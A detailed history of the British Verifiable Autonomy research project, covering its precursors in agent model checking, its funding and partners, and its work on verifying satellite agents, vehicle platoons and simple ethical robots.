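# The EPSRC Verifiable Autonomy project: origins, funding, partners and people

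## Before the grant: how Liverpool learned to verify an agent's decisions, 2006–2012

Verifiable Autonomy was a £1.4 million British research project that began in 2014 and set out to prove mathematically what autonomous robots and vehicles would decide to do. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body, funded it. The University of Liverpool lists the partners as its own computer scientists, control scientists at the University of Sheffield and roboticists at the University of the West of England (UWE). According to UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy*, the purpose was to build autonomous systems "that are verifiably correct". Researchers at Liverpool had developed the project's central method some years before, in two earlier EPSRC projects, the first about programming languages and the second about satellites.

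### Agents, beliefs and proofs

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do, without direct human control. Such systems are useful where no operator can be present, as on a deep space probe, or where events move too fast for a human to respond, as when unmanned aircraft must avoid a collision. Computer scientists call the part that makes the decisions an agent, even if nobody can explain its choices. Michael Fisher, who led the Liverpool side of all three projects, wanted a stricter standard, and his lecture slides *Verifiable Autonomy* (Fisher, 2015) define a rational agent as one that has explicit reasons for its choices and can explain them if needed.

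Fisher uses the example of an aeroplane. The autopilot holds the path, keeps the aircraft level and steers round obstacles, while the human pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. An autonomous aircraft keeps the autopilot, but a rational agent makes the pilot's decisions.

Programmers usually build rational agents on the BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) model. A belief is a statement that the program stores and treats as true, though it may be incomplete or false. Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals that the agent is actively pursuing. The programmer also supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. In one of Fisher's sample plans, the trigger is the goal of eating, and the condition is that the agent believes it has money and no food. The steps are to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and add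 the belief that it has eaten. The agent's reasons for going to the shop are therefore in the program in readable form, where a person or another program can inspect them.

Formal verification can do that second kind of inspection. It proves by mathematical or logical methods that a system has a stated property. Testing cannot do this, because it covers only the cases somebody thought to try. One method of formal verification, theorem proving, derives the property from a logical description of the system, but it usually takes an expert and a lot of time. Model checking is more automatic. A program explores every state that a model of the system can reach and looks for a run that breaks the property. However, somebody has to write the model, and it may differ from the real software. *Program* model checking avoids this problem by exploring the runs of the actual program, but it is much slower.

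### One checker for many languages

Fisher's group had practical reasons to care about this before the first of the two projects began. In July 2005 Fisher directed Liverpool's Verification Laboratory. *Liverpool scientists to develop space robots with NASA* (2005) describes the laboratory's work with a NASA research institute on software for robots that would run whole missions without supervision. Around the same time, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues were verifying programs in AgentSpeak, a BDI language. They automatically translated each program into the input language of Spin, an existing model checker, or into Java for another, Java PathFinder (JPF).

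The translation worked, but only for AgentSpeak. Many other agent languages defined goals and plans differently, and each would have needed its own hand-made encoding. EPSRC funded a project called Model Checking Agent Programming Languages to avoid this. The project's web page, the University of Liverpool's *MCAPL*, gives an expected start date of 1 September 2006 and a length of 30 months. Rafael Bordini led it at Durham and Fisher at Liverpool, with Michael Wooldridge as a further investigator. Louise Dennis, who worked on every later stage of this research, and Matt Webster were postdoctoral researchers at Liverpool, and Berndt Farwer was one at Durham.

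Their solution was a shared layer of Java code, the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL). It contains ready-made versions of the components that BDI languages share: a belief store, a plan library, a set of intentions, and rules for the cycle in which an agent perceives, picks a plan and acts. To verify programs in a new language, a developer builds an interpreter for it from these components, and the model checker has to handle only the components. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues report in *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011) that an interpreter for the language SAAPL took about a week to write and debug, and one for GOAL took about two. They also verified a system in which agents in three different languages worked together.

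The third of those languages was Gwendolen, which Dennis and Farwer created to test the AIL and its connection to JPF. The group later wrote its satellite software in Gwendolen.

The checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), sits on top of the AIL. It has a small logical language for stating the properties to be checked, such as that Fisher's hungry agent, whenever it has the goal of eating, will eventually believe that it has eaten. The language has symbols for "always" and "eventually", and others for what an agent believes, has as a goal, intends or has just done.

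1. AJPF turns the property into an automaton, a small device that keeps track of whether the run so far is compatible with the property.
2. It starts the agent's program on JPF's special version of the Java virtual machine, which can save the state of a program and return to it later.
3. The agent goes through one reasoning cycle. AJPF then looks up the agent's current beliefs, goals and intentions, compares them with the property, and lets the agent go through another.
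4. Wherever the run could continue in more than one way, JPF marks the place, follows one branch, and comes back for the others. Inputs from outside produce such forks. The researchers supply a stand-in for the environment that chooses the agent's perceptions at random, and JPF explores every value that the random choice could have taken.
5. When a branch arrives at a state that JPF has already seen, JPF abandons it, since nothing new can follow. An agent may run for ever, but as long as it has finitely many distinct states the search comes to an end.

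If no branch breaks the property, it holds for every possible run under the chosen inputs. If the sample plan is our agent's only one, the agent would fail, because on the branch where it never believes it has money, the plan never applies and the agent never eats.

Verification with AJPF was slow. Dennis and colleagues reran an example from the earlier AgentSpeak work, in which two robots on a five-by-five grid find and burn two pieces of garbage. The old translation into Spin had explored 333,413 states in 65 seconds. AJPF explored 23,655 states in nine hours, more than a second per state, because each step of the agent runs many low-level Java instructions. The number of states also grew exponentially as the researchers added agents to their other test programs. The shared layer does not seem to have caused the slowness, since the older AgentSpeak translation into Java had needed 18 hours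 to check the same property on JPF, though the comparison is rough because JPF had changed in the meantime. In the later *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster used AJPF to generate a model of the agent program and passed that model to other checkers, including Spin.

### A pilot for satellites

The second project, Engineering Autonomous Space Software, gave the checker a more serious application. It started on 1 December 2008 and ran for 42 months, according to the University of Liverpool's *Engineering Autonomous Space Software*. It was Fisher's first project with Sandor Veres, a control engineer then at the University of Southampton, who moved to Sheffield in October 2012. The University of Liverpool's leaflet *Engineering Autonomous Space Software* describes Dennis and Alexei Lisitsa as working on agents and logic at Liverpool, while Nick Lincoln built and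 programmed robotic systems at Southampton. The proposal, preserved in the University of Southampton's *Engineering Autonomous Space Software*, mentions the Southampton team's experience with control software for real satellites.

A satellite in low orbit passes over a ground station for only five to fifteen minutes at a time, so there is good reason to let it handle some problems itself. The usual control software can do little of this. It is a feedback loop that compares sensor readings with expected ones and adjusts the thrusters by small amounts. This works very well for following a smooth path but poorly for abrupt changes, such as sudden evasive action or a switch to a spare component. A BDI agent has the opposite strengths. An established way to combine the two was the hybrid automaton, which puts equations of motion and discrete switches between modes into a single structure. That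 structure becomes hard to write and check as the decisions get more complicated, so the project kept feedback control and decision-making separate.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes the resulting design, which has four parts. A physical engine runs the feedback control of the hardware. A continuous engine does calculations on request, such as finding a route to a new position. The rational engine, a BDI agent written in a variant of Gwendolen, makes the major decisions. An abstraction engine connects the agent to the other two engines and turns streams of numbers into beliefs. It may receive a fuel pressure of 65.3 and pass nothing on, because the agent doesn't need the figure. If a fuel line ruptures and the pressure drops, the abstraction engine gives the agent the belief that a thruster is broken.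 The agent then selects a plan to switch to the thruster's second fuel line, and the abstraction engine translates this decision into a command for the physical engine.

The team built the system, ran it in simulation and tried it on a hardware test bed at Southampton before proving anything about it. The design turned out to suit verification very well, although the researchers had not written the satellite code with that in mind. Everything the agent could learn about its own satellite had to pass through the abstraction engine, so they could read that engine's code and list every belief that might arrive. They could do the same for messages from other satellites, which were the only other input.

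### The rescue robot

The 2013 paper, published in the journal *Automated Software Engineering* in 2016, introduces the method with a smaller example, in which a robot searches for a person buried in rubble after an earthquake. The rubble is represented as a grid of squares, and the robot can detect the person only when it is in the same square.

The robot's Gwendolen program gives it one goal, to reach a state where it believes it can leave. While any square remains unchecked and its sensors detect no human, it marks its current square as empty and moves to an unchecked one. If its sensors detect a human, it adds the belief that it has found one and messages a second robot, which lifts rubble. If it believes that every square is empty, it concludes that the area is empty and that it can leave.

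One property that Dennis and colleagues wanted to establish was that the robot never gives up early:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The square means "at every moment", and B means "the robot believes". The formula therefore means that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. For the check, they replaced the world with a random choice. Each time the program requested perceptions, it received either "human here" or "no human here", and AJPF followed both branches. The property held on every branch. They give no state count or running time for this example.

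The researchers also used AJPF to prove a second property, on a three-by-three grid. If the robot never believes it sees the human, then for each of the nine squares it will at some time believe it is in that square. This is closer to an actual rescue, but it still concerns only the robot's beliefs. To draw a conclusion about the world, the researchers assumed that the sensors work, so the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square; that the motors work, so the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is; and that the human doesn't move.

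The robot must at some time believe that it sees the human. If it never did, then by the second property it would still at some time believe itself to be in the human's square. Because its motors work, it would really be there, and so would the human, who has not moved. Its working sensors would then make it believe that it sees the human, which is a contradiction. Since the sensors are accurate, the robot has found the human when it believes that it sees them. An automatic theorem prover, the Logics Workbench, confirmed the result for the three-by-three grid.

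Each assumption is necessary. Without the third, the human could crawl from an unchecked square into one the robot has already crossed off. The second matters because the program first adds the belief that the robot is in the new square and only then issues the command to move. A robot with a jammed wheel could therefore cross off the entire grid without leaving its first square, and AJPF's results about its beliefs would all still be true.

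The satellite example better showed how the method could handle software built for another purpose. The code had already been through simulations, in which a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and physical tests, in which people pushed the satellites off course. Model checking still found that the agent lacked plans for some cases in which information changed very quickly, such as when a thruster it had just repaired was reported broken again. The researchers wrote new plans to cover these cases. I think this is the paper's best evidence that exhaustive checking is worth the effort.

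The checks became much larger and slower as more things could go wrong. With no thruster failures, AJPF needed 33 states and ten seconds to show that a satellite would eventually believe it was holding its position, provided that its route planning and manoeuvres succeeded. When any of the three thrusters could break, a comparable check took 16,609 states and an hour and 19 minutes. A stronger property, that the satellite would recover from a break by changing fuel lines, was too large to check for all three thrusters, so Dennis and colleagues checked it for only one.

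### Right decisions on wrong beliefs

The jammed wheel shows the limit of this approach. An engineer would like to prove that nothing bad ever happens (□¬bad), but AJPF proves only that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening (□B¬bad). Such an agent never knowingly chooses a dangerous option, but a faulty sensor can still lead it to choose one.

Dennis and colleagues accept this and give two answers. The first is that nobody can prove the stronger statement about a machine in the real world. A proof that seems to do so relies on a model of the world, and that model's assumptions are deep in its code, where even the people who wrote it may overlook them. In the rescue example, the assumptions are written in the theorem, where anyone can dispute them. The second is that the agent often replaces the human operator of a control system that engineers already trust. In those cases, the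 pressing question is whether the agent would make the same decisions as the operator, given the same information.

They also propose splitting the proof along the same lines as the control system. Model checking can handle the agent's discrete choices, mathematical analysis and theorem proving can handle continuous motion, and logic can combine the results. Their example is a car with adaptive cruise control. Other researchers had already used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that cars do not collide if they obey a certain rule about safe distances. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also had other goals, such as driving at the speed limit, and used AJPF to prove that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. The agent therefore follows the rule that the earlier proof relies on, provided that the software correctly calculates whether the distance is safe.

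This is a reasonable answer, though in 2013 it was still largely a plan. For the satellites, the researchers left verifying the controllers and sensors to others, and in the rescue example they assumed that the sensors and motors were perfect. They wanted to replace such assumptions with probabilities. They might then prove, for example, that if the sensors are right 98% of the time, the agent avoids bad states, as far as it can tell, 97% of the time. Exporting AJPF's models to PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, was a first step.

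## Forming the consortium and winning the grant, 2012–2014

Liverpool's proofs about satellites and rescue robots covered decisions but not sensors, motors or the physical world. Extending the proofs required people who built controllers and robots. Fisher already worked with two such groups, and Verifiable Autonomy brought them together. He had collaborated with Veres on satellites since 2008, and with Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE, on swarms of small robots since at least 2005.

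### One pilot for many machines

When Veres moved from Southampton to Sheffield in October 2012, a second project with Fisher, Reconfigurable Autonomy, was already under way. The University of Liverpool's *Michael Fisher* dates it from May 2012 to October 2016, so it began in the month the satellite project ended. The University of Liverpool's *Reconfigurable Autonomy* names Southampton as a partner in its first sentence but Sheffield in its list of departments, presumably because of Veres's move. The third partner was the Surrey Space Centre, which worked on spacecraft autonomy.

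By then the researchers had built agents of much the same design to control satellites, unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles. In *Reconfigurable Autonomy*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014) asked whether one common architecture could serve all such machines, with each new machine needing only a new configuration. They expected this to save work, and to make the software more reliable because they would analyse and refine the same core with each use.

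A harder problem arises when the machine changes while it is running. A spacecraft may lose a thruster, or its engineers may send it a better controller. The agent then has to switch controllers and perhaps revise its plans and goals. To do this sensibly, it needs descriptions of what the old component provided, what the new one provides, and what the new one requires from the rest of the system. The team proposed to write these descriptions in sEnglish, a form of English with semi-formal meanings. An engineer defines each sentence using simpler sentences, until the simplest ones correspond to pieces of code.

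The 2014 paper is a position paper that mostly describes plans. One of the project's six aims was to consider how to formally analyse the reliability of the common core, and Verifiable Autonomy in effect expanded that aim into a whole project.

Sheffield was also becoming a larger partner. Veres (2014), in *Autonomous Systems and Robotics at ACSE*, described a research group that had started in mid-2013 with nine core members and a year later had more than 30 affiliated researchers and about £4.8 million from EPSRC. Its six topics ranged from power networks to walking aids and included formal verification. Under formal verification, Veres listed using supercomputers to analyse robot behaviour and studying how robots can make decisions ethically. Sheffield therefore had its own interest in the new project's subject, as well as skill with controllers.

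### Swarms and robot assistants

Fisher's work with Winfield began with robot swarms, which are groups of simple, often identical robots that carry out a task together. The engineer writes rules for a single robot but wants a guarantee about what the whole group will do, which is hard to predict from those rules.

In December 2005, Winfield, Sa and colleagues took up this problem in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*. Two of the five authors worked at UWE and the other three, including Fisher and Clare Dixon, at Liverpool. They used temporal logic, on which AJPF's property language also draws, to specify what a swarm should do. A proof must also show that the robots satisfy the specification. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) attempted this by using model checking to find out whether all possible behaviours of a swarm met a stated requirement.

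Little of the swarm method could carry over directly to Verifiable Autonomy, because robots in a swarm follow simple local rules, whereas BDI agents choose between plans. But the collaboration gave the two groups years of practice in applying logic to robots that Winfield's laboratory built. It also involved Wenguo Liu, who later worked on Verifiable Autonomy. Dixon lists him among the Bristol collaborators in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*.

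UWE Bristol's *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, a case study for a national assessment of research, credits Winfield and Fisher with bringing formal methods and robotics together "for the first time". This claim is doubtful, since Fisher's laboratory was already working with a NASA research institute on robot software in July 2005, before the first swarm paper appeared. Universities write these case studies to show their research at its best. The papers support the more modest claim that the two had worked together for almost a decade before the grant.

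A second connection was the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, which UWE shares with the University of Bristol and where Winfield worked. In 2013 the laboratory joined Liverpool and the University of Hertfordshire in Trustworthy Robotic Assistants, a project on robots that help people directly, for example during recovery from illness. Robotics Tomorrow's *BRL Collaborates in Project to Develop Trustworthy Robotic Assistants* (2013) gives its budget as £1.2 million over three and a half years, all from EPSRC. UK Research and Innovation's grants database records £378,892 of this for Liverpool, and the University of Hertfordshire's *Trustworthy Robotic Assistants* lists £375,541 for Hertfordshire.

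One of the test robots was BERT, which had already passed components to people in manufacturing experiments. The researchers wanted to know whether such a robot moves safely and whether it ever makes an unsafe move knowingly. Engineers can investigate its safety by watching it move, but to tell whether it acted knowingly they need access to what it believed at the time, which BDI agents provide. According to the Autonomy and Verification Network, a research group that grew out of this work, the project combined formal verification with simulation-based tests and evaluation by users. In the University of Liverpool's *Making robots more trustworthy* (2013), Fisher explained that such a mixture was needed because trustworthiness depends on the robot's behaviour, the physical reliability of its interactions, and whether people perceive it as safe.

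Fisher and Dixon led the Liverpool team, Kerstin Dautenhahn led the Hertfordshire team, and Kerstin Eder of the University of Bristol was principal investigator at the Bristol laboratory. Neither announcement mentions Winfield. The project is therefore good evidence that researchers at Liverpool and the laboratory knew how to work together, but the evidence for Fisher's personal link with Winfield comes from the swarm papers.

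### A robot with a simulation inside

Winfield also brought a method for predicting the consequences of a robot's possible actions. UWE Bristol traces the idea to an earlier EPSRC project, The Emergence of Artificial Culture in Robot Societies, for which Winfield received £735,507. The project ran from 1 September 2007 to 31 August 2011, according to the University of Exeter.

The researchers used robots in place of social animals to study how culture might arise in a group. *Experiments in artificial culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) describes the experiments. Small two-wheeled robots called e-pucks took turns performing sequences of movements and imitating one another, and they could observe each other only through their own sensors. The copies were often poor. In one run, a robot moved in a triangle and a second robot copied it as an angular figure of eight. Two accurate copies followed,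 and the figure of eight came to dominate the pair's memories. Such errors were useful because the researchers wanted to see how behaviour changes as it spreads.

The copying robots could watch, remember and repeat actions, but they could not work out the results of an action before they took it. Winfield's later robots could do this because they contained a simulation of themselves, nearby robots and their surroundings, which Winfield and Blackmore call a consequence engine. The idea came partly from the artificial culture project, but Winfield and Blackmore also credit the theory that thinking is a form of simulation and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of minds that generate possible actions and test them.

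The engine works in a loop:

1. It sets up its simulator to match the objects and other robots that the real robot currently detects. The simulator also contains a model of the robot itself and an exact copy of its controller.
2. It generates the robot's possible next actions, typically 30 of them, and simulates each one for ten seconds into the future.
3. It evaluates the predicted outcomes and uses the results to influence which action the real controller selects.
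4. Half a second after the loop began, it starts again with fresh information.

Thirty simulations of ten seconds each make 300 seconds of simulated time. If the engine runs them one after another within half a second, the simulator has to run at least 600 times faster than real time. At that speed it can't include much detail, and its predictions can only be as good as the models it uses.

Ethics can enter at the third step. If the evaluation considers only damage to the robot, the engine helps the robot protect itself, but if it also considers harm to a person nearby, the robot may choose to put itself at risk to protect that person. The project calls a robot ethical if it explicitly takes such considerations into account when choosing what to do. Winfield, Blum and Liu published a paper on a robot of this kind at a conference in Birmingham on 1–3 September 2014. UWE Bristol counts the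 paper among the outputs of Verifiable Autonomy, but Liverpool's grant began only that month, so the research must have started earlier.

The consequence engine complemented Liverpool's method. AJPF could prove which option an agent would choose, given its beliefs about the options, but the agent needed a source for those beliefs. The engine's simulation could supply beliefs about the future, as the abstraction engine on the satellites had supplied beliefs about the present.

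### The investigators and their objectives

Verifiable Autonomy had a principal investigator, the academic who holds a grant and is responsible for it, at each university. In 2014 Fisher was a professor of computer science at Liverpool and directed its Centre for Autonomous Systems Technology, which the university describes as a collaboration between researchers in computer science, electronics and engineering. Veres was a professor in Sheffield's Department of Automatic Control and Systems Engineering, with experience of controllers for satellites and unmanned aircraft.

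Winfield, a professor who had been at UWE since 1991, described two specialities in *Alan Winfield*, an account for the public: building swarms of robots that behave like social insects, and writing and lecturing on the place of robots in society. The second had led to work on ethics. Between 2006 and 2013 EPSRC funded two of Winfield's projects that dealt with the ethics of robotics, and Winfield helped to write the *Principles of Robotics* for EPSRC and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. In October 2013 Winfield and the astronomer Martin Rees briefed a G8 committee on the risks of robotics and AI.

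The University of Liverpool's website for Verifiable Autonomy lists Louise Dennis under "Researchers", separately from the three principal investigators. The list shows who was responsible for the grants but is a poor guide to who developed the ideas, since Dennis was first author on the papers about AJPF, the satellites and Reconfigurable Autonomy.

The website gives one general reason for the project, which is that without guarantees that autonomous systems work and are safe, engineers will not accept them, regulators will not allow them and the public will not trust them. It then lists five objectives, and the limits of the earlier work suggest a more specific reason for each.

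1. Find practical ways to verify agents beyond the program model checking that Liverpool had already developed. That method had been too slow for some of the satellite checks.
2. Prove statements about probability and real time, as well as about beliefs and goals. Probabilities could replace the earlier assumption of perfect sensors. Timing matters because a proof that a car will "eventually" brake is of no use if the car has to stop within two seconds.
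3. Investigate which ethical and legal requirements people actually want to verify, and extend the method to handle them. A model checker can establish that an agent obeys a rule, but somebody must first choose the rule and express it in logic.
4. Develop reliable ways for a machine to learn skills, plans and possibly goals, and find ways to verify a machine that learns. A proof about an agent covers the plans it had at the time. If it later learns another plan, the proof may no longer hold.
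5. Build demonstrators, and use them to assess how effective and practical formal verification is. Liverpool's rescue example had been far smaller than a real search.

The third and fourth objectives were the most open-ended. The researchers had PRISM as a candidate tool for probability, but no tool could determine which ethical requirements they should choose.

### The money and the dates

Liverpool received about £640,000 of the project's £1.4 million, under EPSRC grant EP/L024845. The £640,000 figure comes from the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment for which UWE also wrote its case study. The University of Manchester, which Fisher's group later joined, submitted the "Practical Verification" paper by Dennis and colleagues to the REF and stated that the paper had "enabled" the grant. This may overstate the paper's role, since the submission was meant to persuade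 assessors of its importance, but the claim is plausible because the project's first objective starts from the method the paper describes.

UWE Bristol reports £340,338 for its share. If the three universities divided the whole sum, the remaining amount, roughly £420,000, went to Sheffield. This estimate could be off by about £50,000 either way because the £1.4 million total is rounded. On these figures, Liverpool, which led the project, received a little under half of the money, Sheffield about 30% and UWE about a quarter.

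The records differ on when the project ended. UWE Bristol gives 2014–2018 for its grant, and the University of Liverpool's *mdf projects*, a list Fisher compiled while the project was running, gives the same years. However, Liverpool's record of Fisher's grants runs from September 2014 to March 2019, and the university's *Verification Group* lists the project as completed, with the dates 2014–2019.

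The simplest explanation is that Verifiable Autonomy was due to end in 2018 and Liverpool's part continued past that date. Two other projects on Fisher's list fit this pattern. He gave 2018 as the end of a research network on verification, while Liverpool's grant record has May 2019. For a project on sensor software, he gave 2020 and the grant record has December 2021. There is no mention in these records of an extension to Verifiable Autonomy or a reason for one.

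UWE's date may also be correct, because partners in a joint project can hold separate grants with different dates. In Trustworthy Robotic Assistants, for example, Hertfordshire's grant ran from December 2012 to May 2016 and Liverpool's from March 2013 to August 2016. September 2014 to March 2019 is therefore best treated as the period of Liverpool's Verifiable Autonomy grant, with UWE's ending in 2018.

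### The launch

The universities announced the project in December 2014, about three months after Liverpool's grant began. The University of Liverpool's *New research will help robots know their limits* said that future autonomous robots would be safer and would make decisions "that are ethical and follow legislation on robotics". It said the nuclear, aerospace, manufacturing and farming industries were starting to use such machines for work too difficult or dangerous for people. The researchers would also connect their results to existing industrial standards.

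Fisher's promise was narrower than the release's promise of safety. He said Liverpool's techniques would provide "strong mathematical proof about the decisions the systems will make". This fits what AJPF could do, but safety would also depend on sensors and motors.

Veres gave the example of a driverless car whose path is cut off by another car. It can hit that car or brake so suddenly that the car behind cannot stop. Veres said that the onboard system would have to calculate the possible outcomes of several actions quickly and reach an acceptable decision, and that overall safety would improve as a result. Building such a system would require all three partners' skills in order to predict outcomes quickly, control a moving vehicle and prove that the car chooses according to the rules. Someone would also have to decide which collision is more acceptable. The project's third objective was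 to investigate such questions, so ethical decisions were promised in the announcement before the researchers had settled what an ethical requirement should be.

The University of Liverpool's *Press Surrounding the Launch of the Verifiable Autonomy Project* lists 17 items of coverage, including two in Spanish. Eight had the same headline as Liverpool's press release, and two more shared a headline about Bristol's plan to demonstrate "verifiably 'ethical' robots". The *Financial Times* magazine ran "The rise of the (more ethical) machines", and *Mail Online* presented the project as a way to prevent robots from dominating the world. *The Conversation* ran a headline about robots making the right decisions "at least as often as humans do".

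## The project at work: staff, division of labour and joint results, 2014–2019

The researchers held their first full meeting in Veres's department at Sheffield on 5 December 2014, just before the press coverage began. According to the project's blog, Verifiable Autonomy (2014), they discussed open science, ethical robots, vehicle convoys, and how to turn sensor data into something an agent can reason about. Convoys and ethical robots became the main joint studies. Liverpool worked with Sheffield on the convoys and with UWE on the robots. Sheffield also did its own work on probability and learning.

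The meeting also produced plans for workshops on agent verification, on the ethical and legal aspects of autonomous systems, and on verifiable learning. The agent verification workshop took place in Liverpool on 11 September 2015, alongside the robotics conference TAROS. A research network that Fisher also led provided bursaries for PhD students. A workshop on legal and regulatory questions followed at the University of Liverpool's London campus on 22 February 2016. The university's *Activities* lists both workshops but none on verifiable learning, though the list ends in July 2016.

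### The research staff

The University of Liverpool lists five researchers below the three principal investigators: Louise Dennis and Maryam Kamali at Liverpool, Owen McAree at Sheffield, and Wenguo Liu and Dieter Vanderelst at UWE Bristol. Liu and Vanderelst did not overlap at UWE. Liu worked there from April 2008 to January 2015, leaving about four months after Liverpool's grant began, and Vanderelst worked there from April 2015 to August 2016.

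At least two important contributors to the results are missing from the list. Paul Bremner, at UWE since June 2009, was first author of the project's largest paper on ethical robots, published in 2019. The biography printed with it describes him as employed on Verifiable Autonomy. Hongyang Qu worked in Veres's department at Sheffield and wrote papers with Veres on both probability and learning. Those papers don't give Qu's job title or indicate whether the project paid Qu's salary.

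### Joining a platoon

A platoon is a convoy of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, studied platoons in which a professional driver steers the first vehicle and the rest follow automatically. McAree and Veres at Sheffield and Kamali at Liverpool did most of the convoy work, according to Verifiable Autonomy. (The preprint's title page puts McAree at Liverpool and Fisher at Sheffield, apparently by mistake.)

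The difficult moments come when a vehicle joins or leaves. To join in the middle, it goes through these steps:

1. It asks the leader for a place, say in front of vehicle X.
2. The leader tells X to drop back. When X reports a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends its agreement.
3. The human driver of the joining vehicle changes lane.
4. Automatic speed control brings the vehicle to within 20 metres of the one in front, and automatic steering then takes over as well.
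5. The vehicle reports to the leader, which tells X to close the gap to about 5 metres.

If a vehicle changes lane before step 2 is complete, there may be no space for it. A Gwendolen agent in each vehicle makes these decisions, and the researchers wanted proofs about the actual agent code. AJPF could provide them, but it could not represent time and was too slow for a whole platoon. Checking a single agent against every combination of messages and perceptions already took around 12 hours.

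Kamali and colleagues therefore divided the problem. They used AJPF to check one agent at a time, replacing the other vehicles with a stand-in that could send messages after any delay. The stand-in allows everything the real surroundings could do and more, so a property that holds with it should also hold on the road. They checked the platoon as a whole with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. For this, they replaced each agent with a simple automaton that sends and receives the same messages but has no beliefs or goals.

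They proved that the two sets of results can be combined as long as no single requirement mixes time with belief. For example, "the vehicle finishes within five seconds, and it believes it has started" is acceptable because each half can go to a different checker, but "within five seconds, the vehicle believes it has started" is not, because it puts a time limit on a belief.

One of the properties that they checked with AJPF was, in simplified form:

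□(G join ∧ ¬B agreement) ⇒ □¬D change_lane

G means "the agent has the goal" and D means "the agent does". If a vehicle always has the goal of joining but never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane. They also proved that the vehicle never switches on automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front, and that it eventually starts to change lane once it has the leader's agreement.

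The Uppaal model had a leader and three followers. The researchers used it to prove that the gap is already open whenever a vehicle receives an agreement, and that the leader later orders the gap closed unless the new vehicle is last in line. These checks took less than three seconds. The researchers also report that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving 30 to 50. These limits do not match the durations given in the same paper, which are 20 seconds for a lane change and 10 for each other manoeuvre, all give or take five. Joining involves one lane change and three other manoeuvres, so by those durations it should take 30 to 70 seconds. The published limits for both joining and leaving fit exactly if opening or closing a gap takes 20 seconds, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.

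The method has two more serious weaknesses. First, the researchers built the Uppaal model by hand, so it might have differed from the agent code. To guard against this, they expressed the model's behaviour as logical formulas and checked those against the code with AJPF. Second, the proofs only cover a platoon whose communications work. A real platoon needs one procedure for surviving a short message delay and another for breaking up when the delay is too long. When the researchers tried adding these procedures to the agent, AJPF could no longer verify anything, so they left them out.

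Even so, the study made progress on several of the project's objectives. It used more than program model checking, dealt with real time, and examined code that ran in a driving simulator and that the team was transferring to a real vehicle.

### The robot and the hole

The work with UWE started from the ethical robot that Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) presented in the month Liverpool's grant began. Winfield at first doubted that such robots were worth building. In *Ethical robots: some technical and ethical challenges*, he describes "a slow conversion from sceptic to believer" and thanks Fisher for doggedly arguing the case.

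The robot was an e-puck with a consequence engine. It had to reach a target without falling into a hole. Other e-pucks represented humans walking towards the hole, unaware of it. They would turn aside to avoid a collision, so the robot could save them by getting in their way.

In the basic scheme, the robot scores each predicted outcome for itself and for the human: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If all its actions are equally safe for the human, it chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least bad for the human, even if this means a collision. The robots in the experiments used a more flexible version, a weighted sum that also counted progress towards the target.

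The robot never fell into the hole. With one "human" present, it succeeded in every run. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs (both in 9%) and neither in about 42%. The result depended on small differences in which "human" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach them. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, called it a "minimally ethical robot" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

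### Proving the robot's priorities

These experiments showed what the robot did in particular runs. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield wanted to prove that the robot would always choose according to its priorities. AJPF works on Java programs, so they wrote a new version of the engine in Java, which took less than a week.

The new engine goes through the parties in order of importance, with humans first. For each party h, it adds up the severity of the outcomes it predicts from each action, S_h(a), and keeps action a only if

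S_h(a) ≤ S_h(a′) for every other available action a′.

It then repeats this for the next party, using only the actions that remain. As a result, nothing that happens to the robot can outweigh even a small difference for a human. An action that destroys the robot but leaves the human unharmed ranks above one in which the two merely bump into each other.

Their first test used a simulated five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its target, but they could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human it needed to reach. They did prove the weaker result that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never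 comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

They then exported the model to PRISM to calculate probabilities. One human never fell into the hole, while the other fell in with a probability of about 72%. This difference reflects the simulation more than it reflects ethical robots, because the robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the nearest safe square to its target, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human.

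The second test was more informative because it did not depend on the grid. The researchers gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four results: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. There were 16 combinations per action and 65,536 across all four actions. The researchers used AJPF to verify that if the engine ever selects an action that puts the human in the hole, every other action would have done so too. The engine therefore follows its priorities whatever the simulation predicts, although the simulation may be wrong.

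Dennis presented the paper at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015. According to the project, there was much discussion of whether a separate ethical layer could work in more complex situations. Many participants preferred a single score that combines ethical and practical considerations, which suits machine learning better. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged other limits of their engine. It looked only one action ahead, it rated an outcome as equally bad in every context, and somebody else had to supply its priorities.

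### From small wheels to humanoids

Vanderelst and Winfield next added an ethical layer to a Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall. In the four experiments in *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), the robot protected a second humanoid that stood in for a person. But the layer reduced each option to a single number, which made its decisions hard to explain and verify.

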